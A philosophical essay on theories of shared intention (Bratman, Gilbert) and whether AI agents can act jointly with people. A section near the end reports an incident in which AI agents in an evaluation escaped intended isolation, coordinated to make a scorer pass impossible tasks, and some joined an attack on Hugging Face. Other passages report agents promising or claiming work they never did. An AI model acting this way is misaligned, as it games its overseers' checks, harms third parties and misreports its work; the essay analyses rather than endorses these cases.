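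Once people have intentions of this kind, the norms that govern each person's own plans give them reasons to help each other. Suppose you can't get your luggage onto the plane without help. I intend that we travel by way of your taking part, so helping you is a means to what I intend. Means-end coherence then gives me a reason to help, much as it gives a solo traveler a reason to buy a ticket. Consistency gives me a reason not to book a flight that you can't take. These reasons apply even if I'm not fond of you. Bratman thinks that the same norms, together with a great deal of skill, explain how the cellist in a string quartet coordinates with the viola player.

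If I still intend that we go but don't get on the plane, I am irrational in the same way as the solo traveler who never buys a ticket. Bratman and Gilbert disagree about whether I have also broken an obligation to you.

An example in Roth's *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments* (2004) supports the idea that these norms apply to each person separately. Two people are going to Las Vegas by car, and only one can drive. If that person says "we intend to drive to Vegas together, but I will not do the driving", the two halves of the sentence conflict. So "we intend" must express the speaker's own commitment as well as the pair's. Roth accepts that each participant is committed but rejects Bratman's account of why, because he does not think an ordinary individual intention can explain the commitment.

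You and I can also have different reasons for going. I may want to see my sister while you want to see the harbor, and our intentions will still interlock and lead us to coordinate. Szigeti describes this as an important reply to Tuomela, since it helps explain how people who disagree about a great deal can still act together.

Szigeti doubts, however, that norms on individuals can achieve as much as Bratman expects. Bratman thinks that if each person with such intentions plans rationally, the group will normally be consistent and coherent too. But in some situations studied in game theory, everyone acts rationally and the result is worse for all of them. This is a weak objection to Bratman, since people in those situations are usually pursuing separate ends and don't have interlocking intentions. The objection may explain why people fail to form a shared intention, but not why a shared intention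 would fail to coordinate them.

Szigeti's other example, Condorcet's voting paradox, is more awkward. Three friends who intend to take a trip together might find that most of them prefer Boston to Paris, most prefer Paris to Rome, and most prefer Rome to Boston. Each has a reason to help settle the destination, but a majority vote won't settle it, even if each friend's own preferences are consistent. Szigeti concludes only that acting together can be difficult. Bratman can accept that, because his account gives the friends a reason to keep bargaining without guaranteeing that they will agree.

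### Sufficient conditions

Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient for sharing an intention. In 1992 he presented an earlier set as both necessary and sufficient, but by 1997 he had dropped the claim of necessity, noting that there might be more than one way to share an intention. Sufficient conditions are all his main aim requires, because if ordinary intentions connected in this way are enough for acting together, we can explain at least some cases of it without Searle's primitive we-intentions. The account is also limited to small groups, though he extended his approach to institutions in 2022.

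Bratman's conditions are meant to be sufficient for shared intention, which doesn't show that people actually share intentions by meeting them. Bratman admits this and argues by inference to the best explanation that, since humans are planners and planning would be enough, planning probably underlies both our organized individual lives and our acting together. This inference is open to challenge from psychology. In *Modest Sociality* (2014), Elisabeth Pacherie suggests that the mental capacities that support individual planning may not be enough for acting together unless something supplements them.

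Ludwig agrees with Bratman on the main points but thinks that some of the conditions are unnecessary. The version he discusses, from Bratman's 2014 book, also requires each person to believe that their intentions depend on each other and will succeed. In a desperate situation, people might intend to escape together, by way of one another's intentions, while doubting that the others will persevere. If they do escape as they intended, they seem to have done so together intentionally. Ludwig concludes that the interlocking intentions may be enough by themselves. Adding the other conditions still gives a sufficient set, but so would adding an irrelevant condition, such as that everyone belongs to the Rotary Club.

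The comparison is a little unfair, because Bratman uses interdependence to explain how I can intend something that depends on you. The disagreement is over whether a person can intend something without being fairly confident of success. Ludwig thinks so, and many people who attempt a desperate escape probably do intend to escape without that confidence.

Ludwig also asks how much mesh the account should require. Sue and Jake agree to paint half a house each, but they misunderstand each other about where Jake will start. Each paints until reaching the place where the other began. Their subplans don't fully mesh, yet they paint the house together. But if Bratman requires too little mesh, his account will include cases where people don't share an intention. Two mafia members in Miami have orders to kidnap each other and take the victim to New York, and each knows that the other plans to lure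 him to the same deserted lot. Their plans mesh until they get there, but they don't share an intention to go to New York. Bratman can avoid the difficulty by requiring subplans to mesh fully, since he is only giving sufficient conditions. But then his account doesn't cover people like Sue and Jake, whose small misunderstandings are very common.

### Intending what is partly up to you

Velleman objects to the first building block. An intention settles a question, so I can intend only what is up to me to settle. A commanding officer can intend that "we" will do something, because the others follow orders. But if you and I decide together to lift a sofa, the decision is supposed to belong to both of us, and Velleman says that the account requires "more discretion than there is to go around". If I have already settled that we will lift it, I seem to have left you nothing to decide, and if I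 leave it to you, I haven't settled it.

Bratman replies that I can settle what we will do without taking the decision away from you. Our intentions depend on each other, so if I intend that we travel to Boston, I can be fairly confident that you will intend it too, partly because I do, and that our two intentions will get us there. My intention therefore settles the matter, and so does yours. You keep control because I expect us to get to Boston only through your own decision to come.

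In a footnote to the published paper, Velleman says that Bratman has refuted the objection, and that he leaves it in the text only because Bratman discusses it. He would now make the weaker claim that intentions about how "we" will act do not by themselves solve the problem of sharing a decision, but restate it in a form that Bratman has shown how to solve.

*Joint Action Lecture 04* quotes Roth on a related worry. If Bob is committed to a walk only on condition that Sue is, and Sue only on condition that Bob is, then Bob's commitment depends on itself, and it is not clear that he has one. But each of Bratman's travelers intends outright that they go, rather than intending to go if the other will, though the intention would lapse if the other gave up. Someone still has to form the intention first. This is easy enough when I know that you have been longing to see Boston and will agree as soon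 as I suggest it. It is harder between strangers, who may need to make promises.

### The charge of circularity

Bratman gives "together" its thin meaning because, if "we travel together" already meant that we travel with a shared intention, he would be using shared intention to explain itself. Searle objected to Tuomela and Miller that a thin reading lets in the business-school graduates who have made no pact, but Bratman's other conditions seem to keep them out. The graduates needn't intend to adjust their plans to one another's, and their intentions needn't depend on one another.

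Schmid presses the charge in another way. Two people who intend to have lunch together usually each form a more specific intention, such as to call before noon to arrange a place, and not the further intention that they have lunch together. I might come to intend that we eat at the Japanese restaurant, but only because we already intend to have lunch. So Schmid thinks intentions about what we will do presuppose a shared intention and can't be used to build one.

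Butterfill (2016), in *Planning for Collective Agency*, describes a case that counts against this. A commuter knows that a crowd is about to enter an elevator and that the elevator will break only if she gets in too. She can intend that they, the commuters, break the elevator, although nobody shares her intention and the others would be horrified. So a person can intend that a group do something without the group having any shared intention. Schmid may still be right that people with lunch plans rarely think in this way, but that is a point about psychology and doesn't make Bratman's account circular.

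Thin descriptions are harder to find for some activities than for others. Two people can travel on the same plane without acting together, but it's unclear how they could have a conversation without acting together. Conversation is one of Bratman's own examples. If it has no thin description, his conditions would cover fewer activities than he hopes, though they could still be sufficient for the rest.

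### Butterfill's two drivers

Butterfill makes the opposite objection, that Bratman's conditions count too many cases as shared intention. He begins with two gangsters who pull guns on each other at the same moment, each saying "Let's walk!" Each intends that the two of them walk, and they do, but they don't walk together the way friends do. Bratman's interlocking condition excludes this case, because a gangster can't rationally intend both to force the other man to walk and to have him walk by way of his own intention.

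In Butterfill's proposed counterexample, Ayesha and Beatrice are in a moving car, each with one wrist handcuffed to the steering wheel. They are about equally strong, so neither can steer alone. Ayesha wants them both to die and plans to force Beatrice at gunpoint to help drive the car over a cliff. A jolt throws the gun out of reach, but Ayesha then realizes that Beatrice wants the same thing. She still intends that they drive over the cliff, but now by way of both their intentions. Beatrice reasons the same way, and all of this is common knowledge. They seem to meet Bratman's conditions, yet each treats the other's intention merely as an opportunity to exploit, unlike Thelma and Louise, the friends who drive off a cliff together in the film.

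Interdependence doesn't exclude this case, since without the gun neither woman can carry out her plan unless the other goes along. But Bratman could reply that Ayesha and Beatrice do share an intention, even though they hate each other. If Beatrice's hand slipped from the wheel, Ayesha would have a reason to help her. Bratman already allows participants to have different reasons, and nothing in his account requires the reasons to be friendly. Butterfill says the example is not decisive, and in the lecture notes *A Counterexample to Bratman* he says he is no longer sure it works.

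The notes contain a second attempted counterexample to Bratman's conditions. Ayesha and Ahmed can each tilt a table along only one axis. Ayesha intends that they make a ball hit a red square, Ahmed intends that they make it hit a blue cross, and each relies on the other's intention to get the result. They don't share an intention, since they intend different things. Beatrice and Baldric are in the same position, except that they happen to have the same target, and neither makes any use of that fact. Butterfill argues that Beatrice and Baldric therefore don't share an intention either, although they meet Bratman's conditions.

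This objection is better, because it points to something missing that does seem to matter when people act together. Bratman himself says that each participant treats the success of the joint activity as a common standard, and Beatrice and Baldric don't. He might answer that his conditions already exclude them, because each has to intend that they succeed by way of the other's *corresponding* intention, and someone who ignores that the intentions match doesn't intend that. The 1993 wording is less clear on this point. If the answer fails, Bratman would have to add a condition that the participants rely on having the same aim, which he could do without giving up his view that ordinary intentions are enough.

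### Children and simpler creatures

Young children do things together before they seem able to have intentions about other people's intentions. Szigeti notes that critics make the same point about animals. In *Towards a Blueprint for a Social Animal*, Butterfill and Pacherie (2020) try to show how such cooperation could work. They describe an imaginary creature, Alphonso, who can tell what others' actions are aimed at but does not understand that others have intentions or knowledge. Alphonso finds one of his kin pushing a boulder that blocks the path and is too heavy for either of them to move alone. He joins in, and they rock it in rhythm until it gives way.

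Hunting a wild pig is harder because attacking alone would be dangerous. People could rely on common knowledge that they had all seen the pig. Alphonso joins a hunt when the pig is so noisy or conspicuous that the others are almost certain to have noticed it. He can also join when the pig is less conspicuous, if he can see that the others have it in view or are reacting to it. These rules work often enough, but they give the hunters no way to choose between two equally conspicuous pigs.

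Bratman's point about tacit contents may help with older children, who might be disposed to adjust to a partner's plans without being able to describe them. It doesn't help with Alphonso, who has no concept of an intention and so can't have even tacit intentions about one. To account for Alphonso, Bratman has to reply that his conditions are only sufficient. This reply is consistent, but it weakens his inference to the best explanation, because if children act together in some simpler way, adults may often do so too. If the conditions are only sufficient, a child or an AI agent who doesn't meet them might also still share an intention in some other way.

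## Whether AI agents meet Bratman's conditions

For Searle, whether Clerk can take part depends on whether it has a mind. Bratman defines intentions by their role in planning, so any state that guides planning as an intention does could count as one, whatever it is made of. This makes his account the most open of the three to machines. A follower of Searle can still object that Clerk's states lack original intentionality and so are not plans about anything. But that objection relies on Searle's theory of mind, which Bratman's account of shared intention doesn't depend on.

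Writers on AI sometimes conflate Searle's theory with Bratman's. *From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate* (2025) argues that an AI system can be a very effective "functional" collaborator for students but never an "authentic" one, because authentic collaboration requires shared intentionality. It cites Bratman on what shared intentionality is, but it bases its case against machines on Searle's Chinese room and on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, to whom it attributes the idea that partners must recognize each other's consciousness. On this point, Bratman requires only that partners be in a position to know each other's intentions.

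### Programs with intentions

Researchers in artificial intelligence took up Bratman's theory early, because a program with limited computing time, much like his traveler, can't think through every detail in advance. Bratman worked on the problem with the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack in the late 1980s. As *Proactive AI* (2026) explains, they treated a plan as a partial commitment, which saves the agent from reconsidering every question whenever something happens. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff then developed belief-desire-intention models, which *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) treats as the main way of conceiving such agents. These programs keep separate records of their beliefs, their goals and the plans they have adopted.

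Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined intention as a choice together with a commitment to it, a definition that *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) counts among the clearest formal statements of Bratman's idea. Roughly, an agent may drop a goal once it believes that it has achieved the goal, that it never will, or that its reason for pursuing it is gone. In *Teamwork* (1991) they extended the definition to groups. Drivers who agree to travel in convoy form a team, unlike drivers who merely coordinate in ordinary traffic. A convoy driver who learns that the road ahead is closed has to tell the others rather than just go home. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's theory of SharedPlans (1996) dealt with groups whose plans are still incomplete. Members intend *to* do their own parts and also intend *that* the group succeed, which leads them to help one another.

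An engineer who built such a program could point to where it stored its intentions. That made it easy to check whether the program met some of Bratman's conditions, though one could easily object that labeling a record "intentions" doesn't make its contents intentions. A language model has no such record, so researchers have to find out whether anything inside it functions as an intention.

### Being settled on a plan

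Bratman's conditions require Clerk and Ben each to intend that *they* settle the month's claims. We first need to know whether a language model can be settled on any plan, and then whether it can intend something that it and Ben do together.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, drew on Bratman to look for goals that form before the action, allow for different means in different circumstances, and last until the action is complete. They gave an open-weight coding model 253 lists of small programming tasks, such as checking whether a list of words contains any palindromes, and examined its internal activity just before it began a task. They found a signal that represented the upcoming task in 122 of the model's components, called attention heads. They then fed this signal into a separate run of the same model and asked what was going on. The model described the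 right task about 60 percent of the time when the signal came from the end of the previous line, and at least 90 percent of the time when it came from the start of the new line, before the model had written any code for the task. When they moved the signal from a Python program into a C++ program, the model wrote C++ code for the same task in up to 96 percent of cases.

So the model does settle on a task, not just on particular words, before carrying it out. It is less clear that the goal lasts. The signal stays recognizable while the model writes the code and fades toward the end. But Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading its instructions, compares them with what it has written and works on whatever remains, rather than carrying the goal forward. When the researchers changed, halfway through a task, what the attention heads took from the instructions, the model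 switched to a different task.

A shopper who checks a list in every aisle still intends to buy what is on it. But if someone swapped the list, the shopper might well notice and wonder why, whereas the model followed the new input. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, since the researchers interfered with its internal signals, and few people's plans would survive similar interference. Still, if the proposal is right, Clerk's plans are only as stable as the text it reads. If Ana rewrites Clerk's instructions overnight and Clerk kept no notes, it will have no earlier plan to weigh against the new one. Bratman's norm of stability counts against changing plans without a reason, and Clerk could change its plans without considering any reasons.

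We could use a definition from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) to find out whether Clerk's goal includes Ben. An agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. A gardener waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money also destroys a neighbor's car, but he doesn't intend to, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Suppose that Clerk takes great care over the rules it drafts for Ben. If a careless draft would suit Clerk just as well once Ben's claims were certain to get settled on time, Clerk intended to get them settled. If Clerk would still take the same care, it was probably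 aiming only at a good draft.

This test has two limitations. First, Ward and colleagues apply it to language models, but their proof that behavior shows what an agent intends assumes that the agent adapts optimally to changed circumstances, and Clerk may not. Second, they say their definition covers the intention *with which* someone acts, not an intention to do something later, so Clerk could pass the test on every claim without having any plans for the future.

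A system can't be settled on doing something tomorrow if nothing will be running tomorrow. A chatbot that replies "I'll remind you in the morning" often can't do so, because it won't run again until the user writes. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, tested how often models make such promises by giving them 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar tasks. With no tools and no information about their own situation, four fairly small open-weight models promised things they couldn't do, or said they had already done them, in 45.9 percent of replies. Telling them what they could and couldn't do nearly halved these failures when the request was impossible. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4 percent of replies, largely because it declined or asked a question. But every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes promised to act and never used the right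 tool, even though it was available.

Bratman's traveler who never buys a ticket is irrational but may still intend to go to Boston. The chatbot with no way to act tomorrow differs because none of its states could guide what it does then. Clerk could have a state that guides its later actions, as long as the insurer's software starts it up for each new claim and lets it keep notes.

### Counting on Ben

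Interlocking requires Clerk to intend that the claims get settled partly through Ben's own intention. At a minimum, Clerk would have to track what Ben plans to do and let that shape its own plans.

At the start of 2026, AI agents were very bad at this, even with one another. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks based on real open-source software. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same program, and the two could message each other at any time. The features were always compatible, but the obvious ways of writing them often clashed. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that wrote both features.

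The researchers read 50 of the failures closely. In 42 percent of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other had carried on as if it weren't. One agent said it would use a function its partner was writing, then worked as though that code would not exist. The agents had exchanged plans, but the partner's plan made no difference to what the agent did. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame. Training teaches models to distrust statements they can't check, which makes sense when a user might be misleading them. But an agent can't check what a partner has done on a separate copy, so it has to take the partner's word.

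An agent with more partners has more plans to keep track of. On 46 tasks where pairs did unusually well, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. *CoCoBench* (2026), a later test of planning for teams that see and act in an environment, reports a smaller decline, from 48.8 percent with two agents to 43.1 percent with four, averaged over all the models. The strongest models hardly declined, and the best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 84.8 percent of the time overall. In some of the test's setups, one planner sees everything the team sees and chooses every move. Such a planner doesn't share an intention with the agents it moves, even if it does very well.

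### When subplans clash

Suppose Clerk drafts a rule sending every water-damage claim to Ben, who is about to go on leave for a week. To meet Bratman's condition on meshing subplans, Clerk would have to be disposed to notice the problem, suggest a change and take Ben's counterproposal seriously.

The pairs of coding agents did some of this. Messaging reduced clashes between their pieces of code, especially when an agent sent a plan at the very start. Clashes occurred in 29.4 percent of those cases and in 51.5 percent of the others. But messaging didn't significantly improve their overall success. The agents were fairly good at agreeing on who would edit which lines and much worse at agreeing on what the code should do. One pair divided up the lines successfully but never discussed the values that their two pieces of code had to use. The agents rarely engaged in real negotiation, in which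 one set out the alternatives and the other chose between them.

Pairs had done much better by September 2026, when Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Relic* that they succeeded on 371 of 469 tasks from the same benchmark, or 79.1 percent. The researchers left out 183 tasks they judged broken, so the earlier figure of 25 percent may understate what pairs could do, although broken tasks would presumably hold back single agents too. On the 47 tasks where they could compare a pair with a single agent using the same model, the pair solved 28 and the single agent solved 26. The difference is too small to show that having a partner helps, but having one no longer halved the success rate.

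In Du and colleagues' system, agents that repeatedly have the same problem propose a rule, such as requiring another agent to review any change to shared code. Once the rule passes a check and is approved, the software helps enforce it. To test how much enforcement mattered, Du and colleagues gave the rules to new agents with no memory of the earlier work. The new agents' programs behaved correctly in 25.4 percent of checks without the rules, 34.6 percent when the agents could read them, and 41.2 percent when the software also enforced them. More than half of the improvement therefore came from reading the rules.

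It's hard to say whether agents in such a system intend their subplans to mesh. A scoring formula determines the routine choices about what to do next, without calling the language model. But people also rely on software to keep their plans compatible. Colleagues whose calendar blocks double bookings may still intend to fit in with each other, because they would sort out a clash themselves if the calendar failed. An agent that sees a recurring problem and proposes a rule to deal with it behaves somewhat like these colleagues, unlike an agent that follows the rule only because the software prevents it from doing otherwise.

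### Going on only while Ben does

Other things being equal, Clerk's intention should persist if Ben's does and lapse if Ben's lapses. For Bratman, it has to lapse *because* Ben's has, for instance because clearing the backlog is impossible without him. A programmer could easily make Clerk stop whenever Ben logs off, but that wouldn't meet this condition. Similarly, Ana's switch lets her decide whether Clerk runs, but it doesn't make Clerk's intention depend on hers.

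Tests of coding agents provide little evidence about this, because they measure whether the finished code works and give neither partner a reason to give up. The nearest evidence concerns broken promises, which account for 32 percent of the failures that Khatua and colleagues examined. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines of the program and later told its partner that it had, but the check was missing from the final code. Cohen and Levesque's convoy driver, by contrast, has to tell the others before giving up.

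A better test would be for Ben to tell Clerk that he is abandoning the old claims and will handle only new ones. If Clerk keeps preparing files on the old claims for him, its plan never depended on his. If Clerk asks whether to take over the old claims, or drops them and says so, that is some evidence that its plan did depend on his. The test has to concern a plan that includes Ben, such as clearing all 400 claims, because Clerk can settle its own 300 whatever he does.

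### Out in the open

Ben can know Clerk's intentions if Clerk's messages are a good guide to them. The evidence on that is mixed. The coding agents used as much as 20 percent of their steps on messages, many of which were repetitive, late or false, and they sometimes ignored direct questions. An agent can also promise something without having arranged to do it, as the empty commitments show. People's statements about their plans are unreliable too, but an agent, unlike a human colleague, may not be running the next day to do what it promised.

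In one way, Clerk's intentions could be easier to know than Ben's. Sen Sharma and colleagues developed a method that turns a model's internal activity into a sentence about what it is going to do, and they report that it also gave informative descriptions of a misaligned model's intentions. If the method works on Clerk, Ana could find out what Clerk was about to do without asking it, which she can't do with Ben. But Bratman requires intentions to be open between the participants, and if only Ana can use the method, Ben learns nothing from it. Clerk can know Ben's plans only if they reach the text it reads, so it won't find out if Ben mentions over lunch that he is thinking of changing jobs.

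### The agents on the message board

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI worked together on a far larger scale than any benchmark had tried, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a few days. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

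Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. These agents had a common aim of finding a general way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. The attack grew out of this aim, because they hoped to find information about how the scorer worked.

Some of what the agents did looks very much like sharing an intention. One agent handed out about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active, and agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. The agents also adopted conventions for reserving shared resources and for vetoing one another's proposals. In one small team, a file disappeared while the agent responsible for it wasn't answering messages. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because the team had agreed that only one agent would make changes there. The teammate looked at how the team had handled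 an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The missing agent later returned, thanked its teammate and held off from making changes itself. The agents' subplans had clashed, and they resolved the clash by a procedure they both accepted.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to find out something that would help the others. One agent that had promised to run a risky experiment tried to put it off, and another urged it to keep its word. The first agent then decided to go ahead, although METR couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment.

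But many of the agents that joined the attack seem to have been pursuing similar aims side by side. METR had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. Of these, 97 showed an interest in information about the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. Only 25 were acting on an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, hundreds of agents were pursuing the same thing individually more than acting together, and they hurried to where one of them had found it. But METR also found that agents generally shared their discoveries freely, and it saw no sign that they were free-riding on others' work.

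The similarity of their aims is also weaker evidence of shared intention than it may seem, because the agents were copies of the same model or of similar ones, and many had the same or similar tasks. The investigators suggest that this may explain why agents often understood one another's cryptic messages at once. Copies of a model can have matching plans without depending on one another, like the people in the park who all run from the same rain. The team with the missing file is better evidence, because one agent changed what it did in response to what its teammate had and hadn't done.

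The agents looking after the file come close to meeting Bratman's conditions, at least if functional intentions are enough. The 700 attackers probably don't meet them as a group, since few of them seem to have intended that all 700 succeed by way of one another's intentions. Bratman meant his account only for small groups. It is also hard to be sure what the agents intended, because the investigators relied heavily on AI systems that were often unreliable, and about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined contained falsified entries, which seemed to be small tests. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer but were quite open with one another, and some signed their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. Bratman's openness condition allows for this, since conspirators can share an intention that they hide from everyone else.

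### Junior participants

Clerk probably doesn't meet all of Bratman's conditions. Its plans may be no more stable than its instructions, and we have no good evidence that they depend on Ben's plans. Since the conditions are only sufficient, Clerk could still be a participant, but anyone who wants to include it needs to describe some lesser way of taking part.

The philosopher Anna Strasser has been working on such a description for some years. *The AI-Stance*, which she wrote with Wilby, begins by rejecting two reasons for excluding machines in advance. The first is Donald Davidson's view that nobody can act intentionally without a large network of beliefs that fit together. On this view, for example, you can't intend to pour coffee unless you believe that coffee is a liquid. Strasser and Wilby reply that infants and some animals seem to act together without such a network, and that children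 couldn't grow into intentional action gradually if it were all or nothing. The second is Searle's claim that minds are biological. They reply that biology may be just one way to realize agency.

Strasser and Wilby then propose a minimal kind of joint action that sets different conditions for the person and the machine, so the machine doesn't need everything that an adult human participant has. They think some machines are more than tools because these machines act with a degree of autonomy, learn from experience and react to social cues. They say the machine can be an expert in means, to the point where the person leaves the means entirely to it, but it has nothing to contribute about ends, because its designers or users supply those. Ben could let Clerk decide how to sort the claims, but not whether the insurer ought to treat its customers generously. Strasser and Wilby call this way of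 regarding a machine the AI-stance, adapting Daniel Dennett's idea that we can predict what a thing will do from its physical makeup, from its design, or by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*, take a similar approach to language models. They suggest that some interactions with AI may be neither mere tool use nor properly social, and that future models might be "junior participants" in asymmetric joint actions. A parent and a small child baking a cake together is a familiar asymmetric case. Only the parent could plan it, and the parent may be to blame if the child's mistake ruins the cake.

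The idea of asymmetric joint action is helpful, but the line between means and ends looks less secure than it did when Strasser and Wilby's paper came out in 2023. They thought that machines could not evaluate ends without artificial general intelligence, which they considered unlikely any time soon. In the OpenAI incident, hundreds of agents worked for the good of a "collective" that nobody had told them to serve. One agent refused to take part in the attack because it judged the activity malicious, and another took part but held back from one step on ethical grounds. These agents may have been applying standards acquired in training rather than choosing their ends from scratch, but people rarely choose their ends from scratch at work either. Ben, for example, takes part in settling the insurer's claims although he didn't choose that goal.

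### A very good tool

A skeptic might say that all of this is a flattering description of sophisticated tool use. A navigation app also works with some autonomy, learns from traffic data, adapts when the driver misses a turn and responds to the driver's voice. If we call the app a junior participant in the drive to Boston, we learn nothing new about how the driver gets there.

This objection works against the features Strasser and Wilby use to distinguish some machines from tools, since the app arguably has versions of them all. Bratman's theory suggests that a better test is whether each side's plans respond to the other's. When the driver misses a turn, the app calculates a new route from the car's position. It doesn't need to consider why the driver left the route, and the driver can't persuade it that the scenic route is better. Now suppose Ben tells Clerk that he'll be away for a week.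 Clerk offers to hold the urgent water-damage claims until he returns and asks him to deal with two disputed ones before he leaves. Ben says he can manage only one, and Clerk changes the schedule. Each has treated the other's plan as a reason to revise their own.

If a tool can negotiate over plans and keep to what it has agreed, calling Clerk a tool doesn't show that it fails any of Bratman's conditions. A skeptic would have to identify a condition that Clerk fails, or else appeal to Searle's view that nothing in Clerk could be a plan.

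Sometimes a condition is missing and the person doesn't realize it. *Acting with AI* (2026), which concerns legal liability for harm caused by AI agents, uses Bratman's conditions to find such cases. It argues that these systems create a "functional illusion" of shared cooperative activity, and that identifying where a system departs from the conditions helps to decide who should be responsible for the resulting harm. It doesn't claim that people and AI systems ever truly share an activity in Bratman's sense, but if the conditions can show that something is missing, they can also show that it is present. Suppose Clerk has promised Ben that it will hold the urgent claims. If Clerk has set nothing up to hold them, Ben is under an illusion. He is right to rely on Clerk's plan if Clerk has set this up and would also hand the claims over early if he came back early, whether he thinks of Clerk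 as a colleague or as a tool.

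## Gilbert's joint commitment

Bratman's conditions do not make participants owe one another anything. If one of his two travelers loses interest in Boston, the other may be disappointed, and may have a complaint if they exchanged promises, but the shared intention is over. Gilbert thinks this leaves out what is central to acting together. On her account, people who intend something together have jointly committed themselves, and none of them can end the commitment alone. Gilbert (2022) illustrates this in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* with José and Marta, who are walking to the bank.

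### Four observations about a walk

Suppose José stops before they get there. Marta can ask him to explain himself, demand that he get moving and tell him off. A passer-by is in no obvious position to do any of this. Gilbert calls José's obligation to keep walking a *directed obligation*, because he owes it to Marta in particular and she has a right against him that he fulfil it. In Gilbert's usage, his owing it to her just means that she has the standing to demand it. Having the standing to tell him off doesn't mean she would be justified in doing so. If José is upset, Marta would do better to ask what is wrong, but she would still have that standing.

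Suppose José announces, "I'm going back home." Marta may feel that he should have checked with her before deciding. Gilbert thinks that, barring some special understanding between the parties, anyone who drops out of a joint action without the others' agreement, which she calls *concurrence*, is at fault. People who can't go on will usually say so, and the others will accept it, so saying "I can't" is useful even when it isn't true.

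When Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue, they walk along together as they talk, with a special understanding that they will do so only as long as it suits them both. If Patty says "I'm stopping here", Fred has nothing to complain about, because her freedom to stop is part of what they are doing. But she might need his agreement to stay with him the whole way. If he says he is going to Central Park and she says she'll go there too, he may agree a little uneasily.

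*Disjunction* is the most contentious of the four observations. José and Marta may have agreed to walk to the bank although neither personally intends to get there. Marta intends to start a quarrel about halfway there, and José intends to complain about his knee. Gilbert thinks getting to the bank is still their collective goal. She adds that a collective goal can motivate people who don't have it as a personal goal, which she calls *motivational sufficiency*. For example, "We are storming the Bastille" is enough to explain why someone is rushing forward.

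Gilbert presents all four as things we would say before we had any theory, but they are not equally secure. Hardly anyone would deny that Marta is entitled to object when José walks off without a word. It is much less obvious that two people who both secretly plan to abandon a walk still have the goal of finishing it.

### Endorsing a goal as a body

Gilbert defines a goal G as the collective goal of A and B if they are jointly committed to endorse G as a body. They are acting together if each acts in light of that commitment in order to help fulfill it. She considers this definition's simplicity an advantage over accounts that need several conditions, though much depends on what "as a body" and "jointly committed" mean.

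For Gilbert, people endorse a goal as a body when they each speak and act so that together they imitate a single person who has adopted it. If José and Marta's goal is to give the spare room one coat of paint, and José has painted a wall, Marta shouldn't paint it again, because a lone painter wouldn't. Bratman has to include meshing subplans in what each person intends, whereas for Gilbert the need to mesh follows from the commitment itself.

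A joint commitment involves a process that creates it and a constraint that results. In the basic case, each party openly expresses readiness for the commitment, and this is common knowledge between them. For example, one person asks "Shall we go to the bank?" and the other says "Sure." The parties can also do this without words, as in Gilbert's example where somebody tells two people to go to London together, and they exchange pleased glances and start working out the details. The parties make a single commitment together, rather than each making their own on condition that the other does too. This avoids Roth's worry about Bob and Sue, whose commitments are each conditional on the other's, so that neither seems able to take effect first.

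In a non-basic case, the parties openly express their readiness to be jointly committed, within certain limits, by some further process, such as the decisions of one of them. Suppose José and Marta go on vacation and agree that Marta will choose each day's outing. When she picks the museum, they are both committed to going there, although José has expressed nothing new. Their agreement covers only outings, so it does not let her choose his job, for example. Their commitment to the museum depends on the basic commitment they made when they set up the arrangement. Gilbert explains authority in the same way.

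The resulting commitment constrains the parties as one. Other things being equal, they ought to pursue the goal, and one party's wish to do something else isn't enough to change that. This "ought" is not a moral one, since people can be jointly committed to robbing a bank. Gilbert thinks that the robbers then have the standing to make demands of one another, although they should neither make those demands nor give in to them. Each party also has an individual commitment to do what the joint one requires, but it exists only as long as the joint one does. José can decide to give up coffee and then change his mind without consulting anybody, but he can't do this with the walk, because he didn't make that commitment alone.

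Gilbert grants that being bound together is not yet the same as owing each other something, so she needs a further step. José and Marta have jointly decided how each of them ought to behave, so each can rebuke the other for going against a decision that is partly their own. She draws on the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who suggested that to demand an action with standing is to demand it as in some sense yours. A critic could accept that Marta helped to make the decision and still ask why that makes José's steps hers. The idea is easier to accept for a walk they arranged together than for a large enterprise that someone joined without much thought. Gilbert's best support for it is her argument elsewhere that joint commitment may be the only source of this kind of obligation.

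### An aim that neither of them has

Disjunction matters for individualism because it separates who makes a collective goal from what those people privately intend. José and Marta make their collective goal themselves, by what they openly express to each other, and nobody else has to exist for them to have it. But the goal needn't match what either of them privately intends, so someone who could read both their minds, but had not heard what they said to each other, might never guess that they had it. The politicians who vote for a ban none of them believes in are in a similar position.

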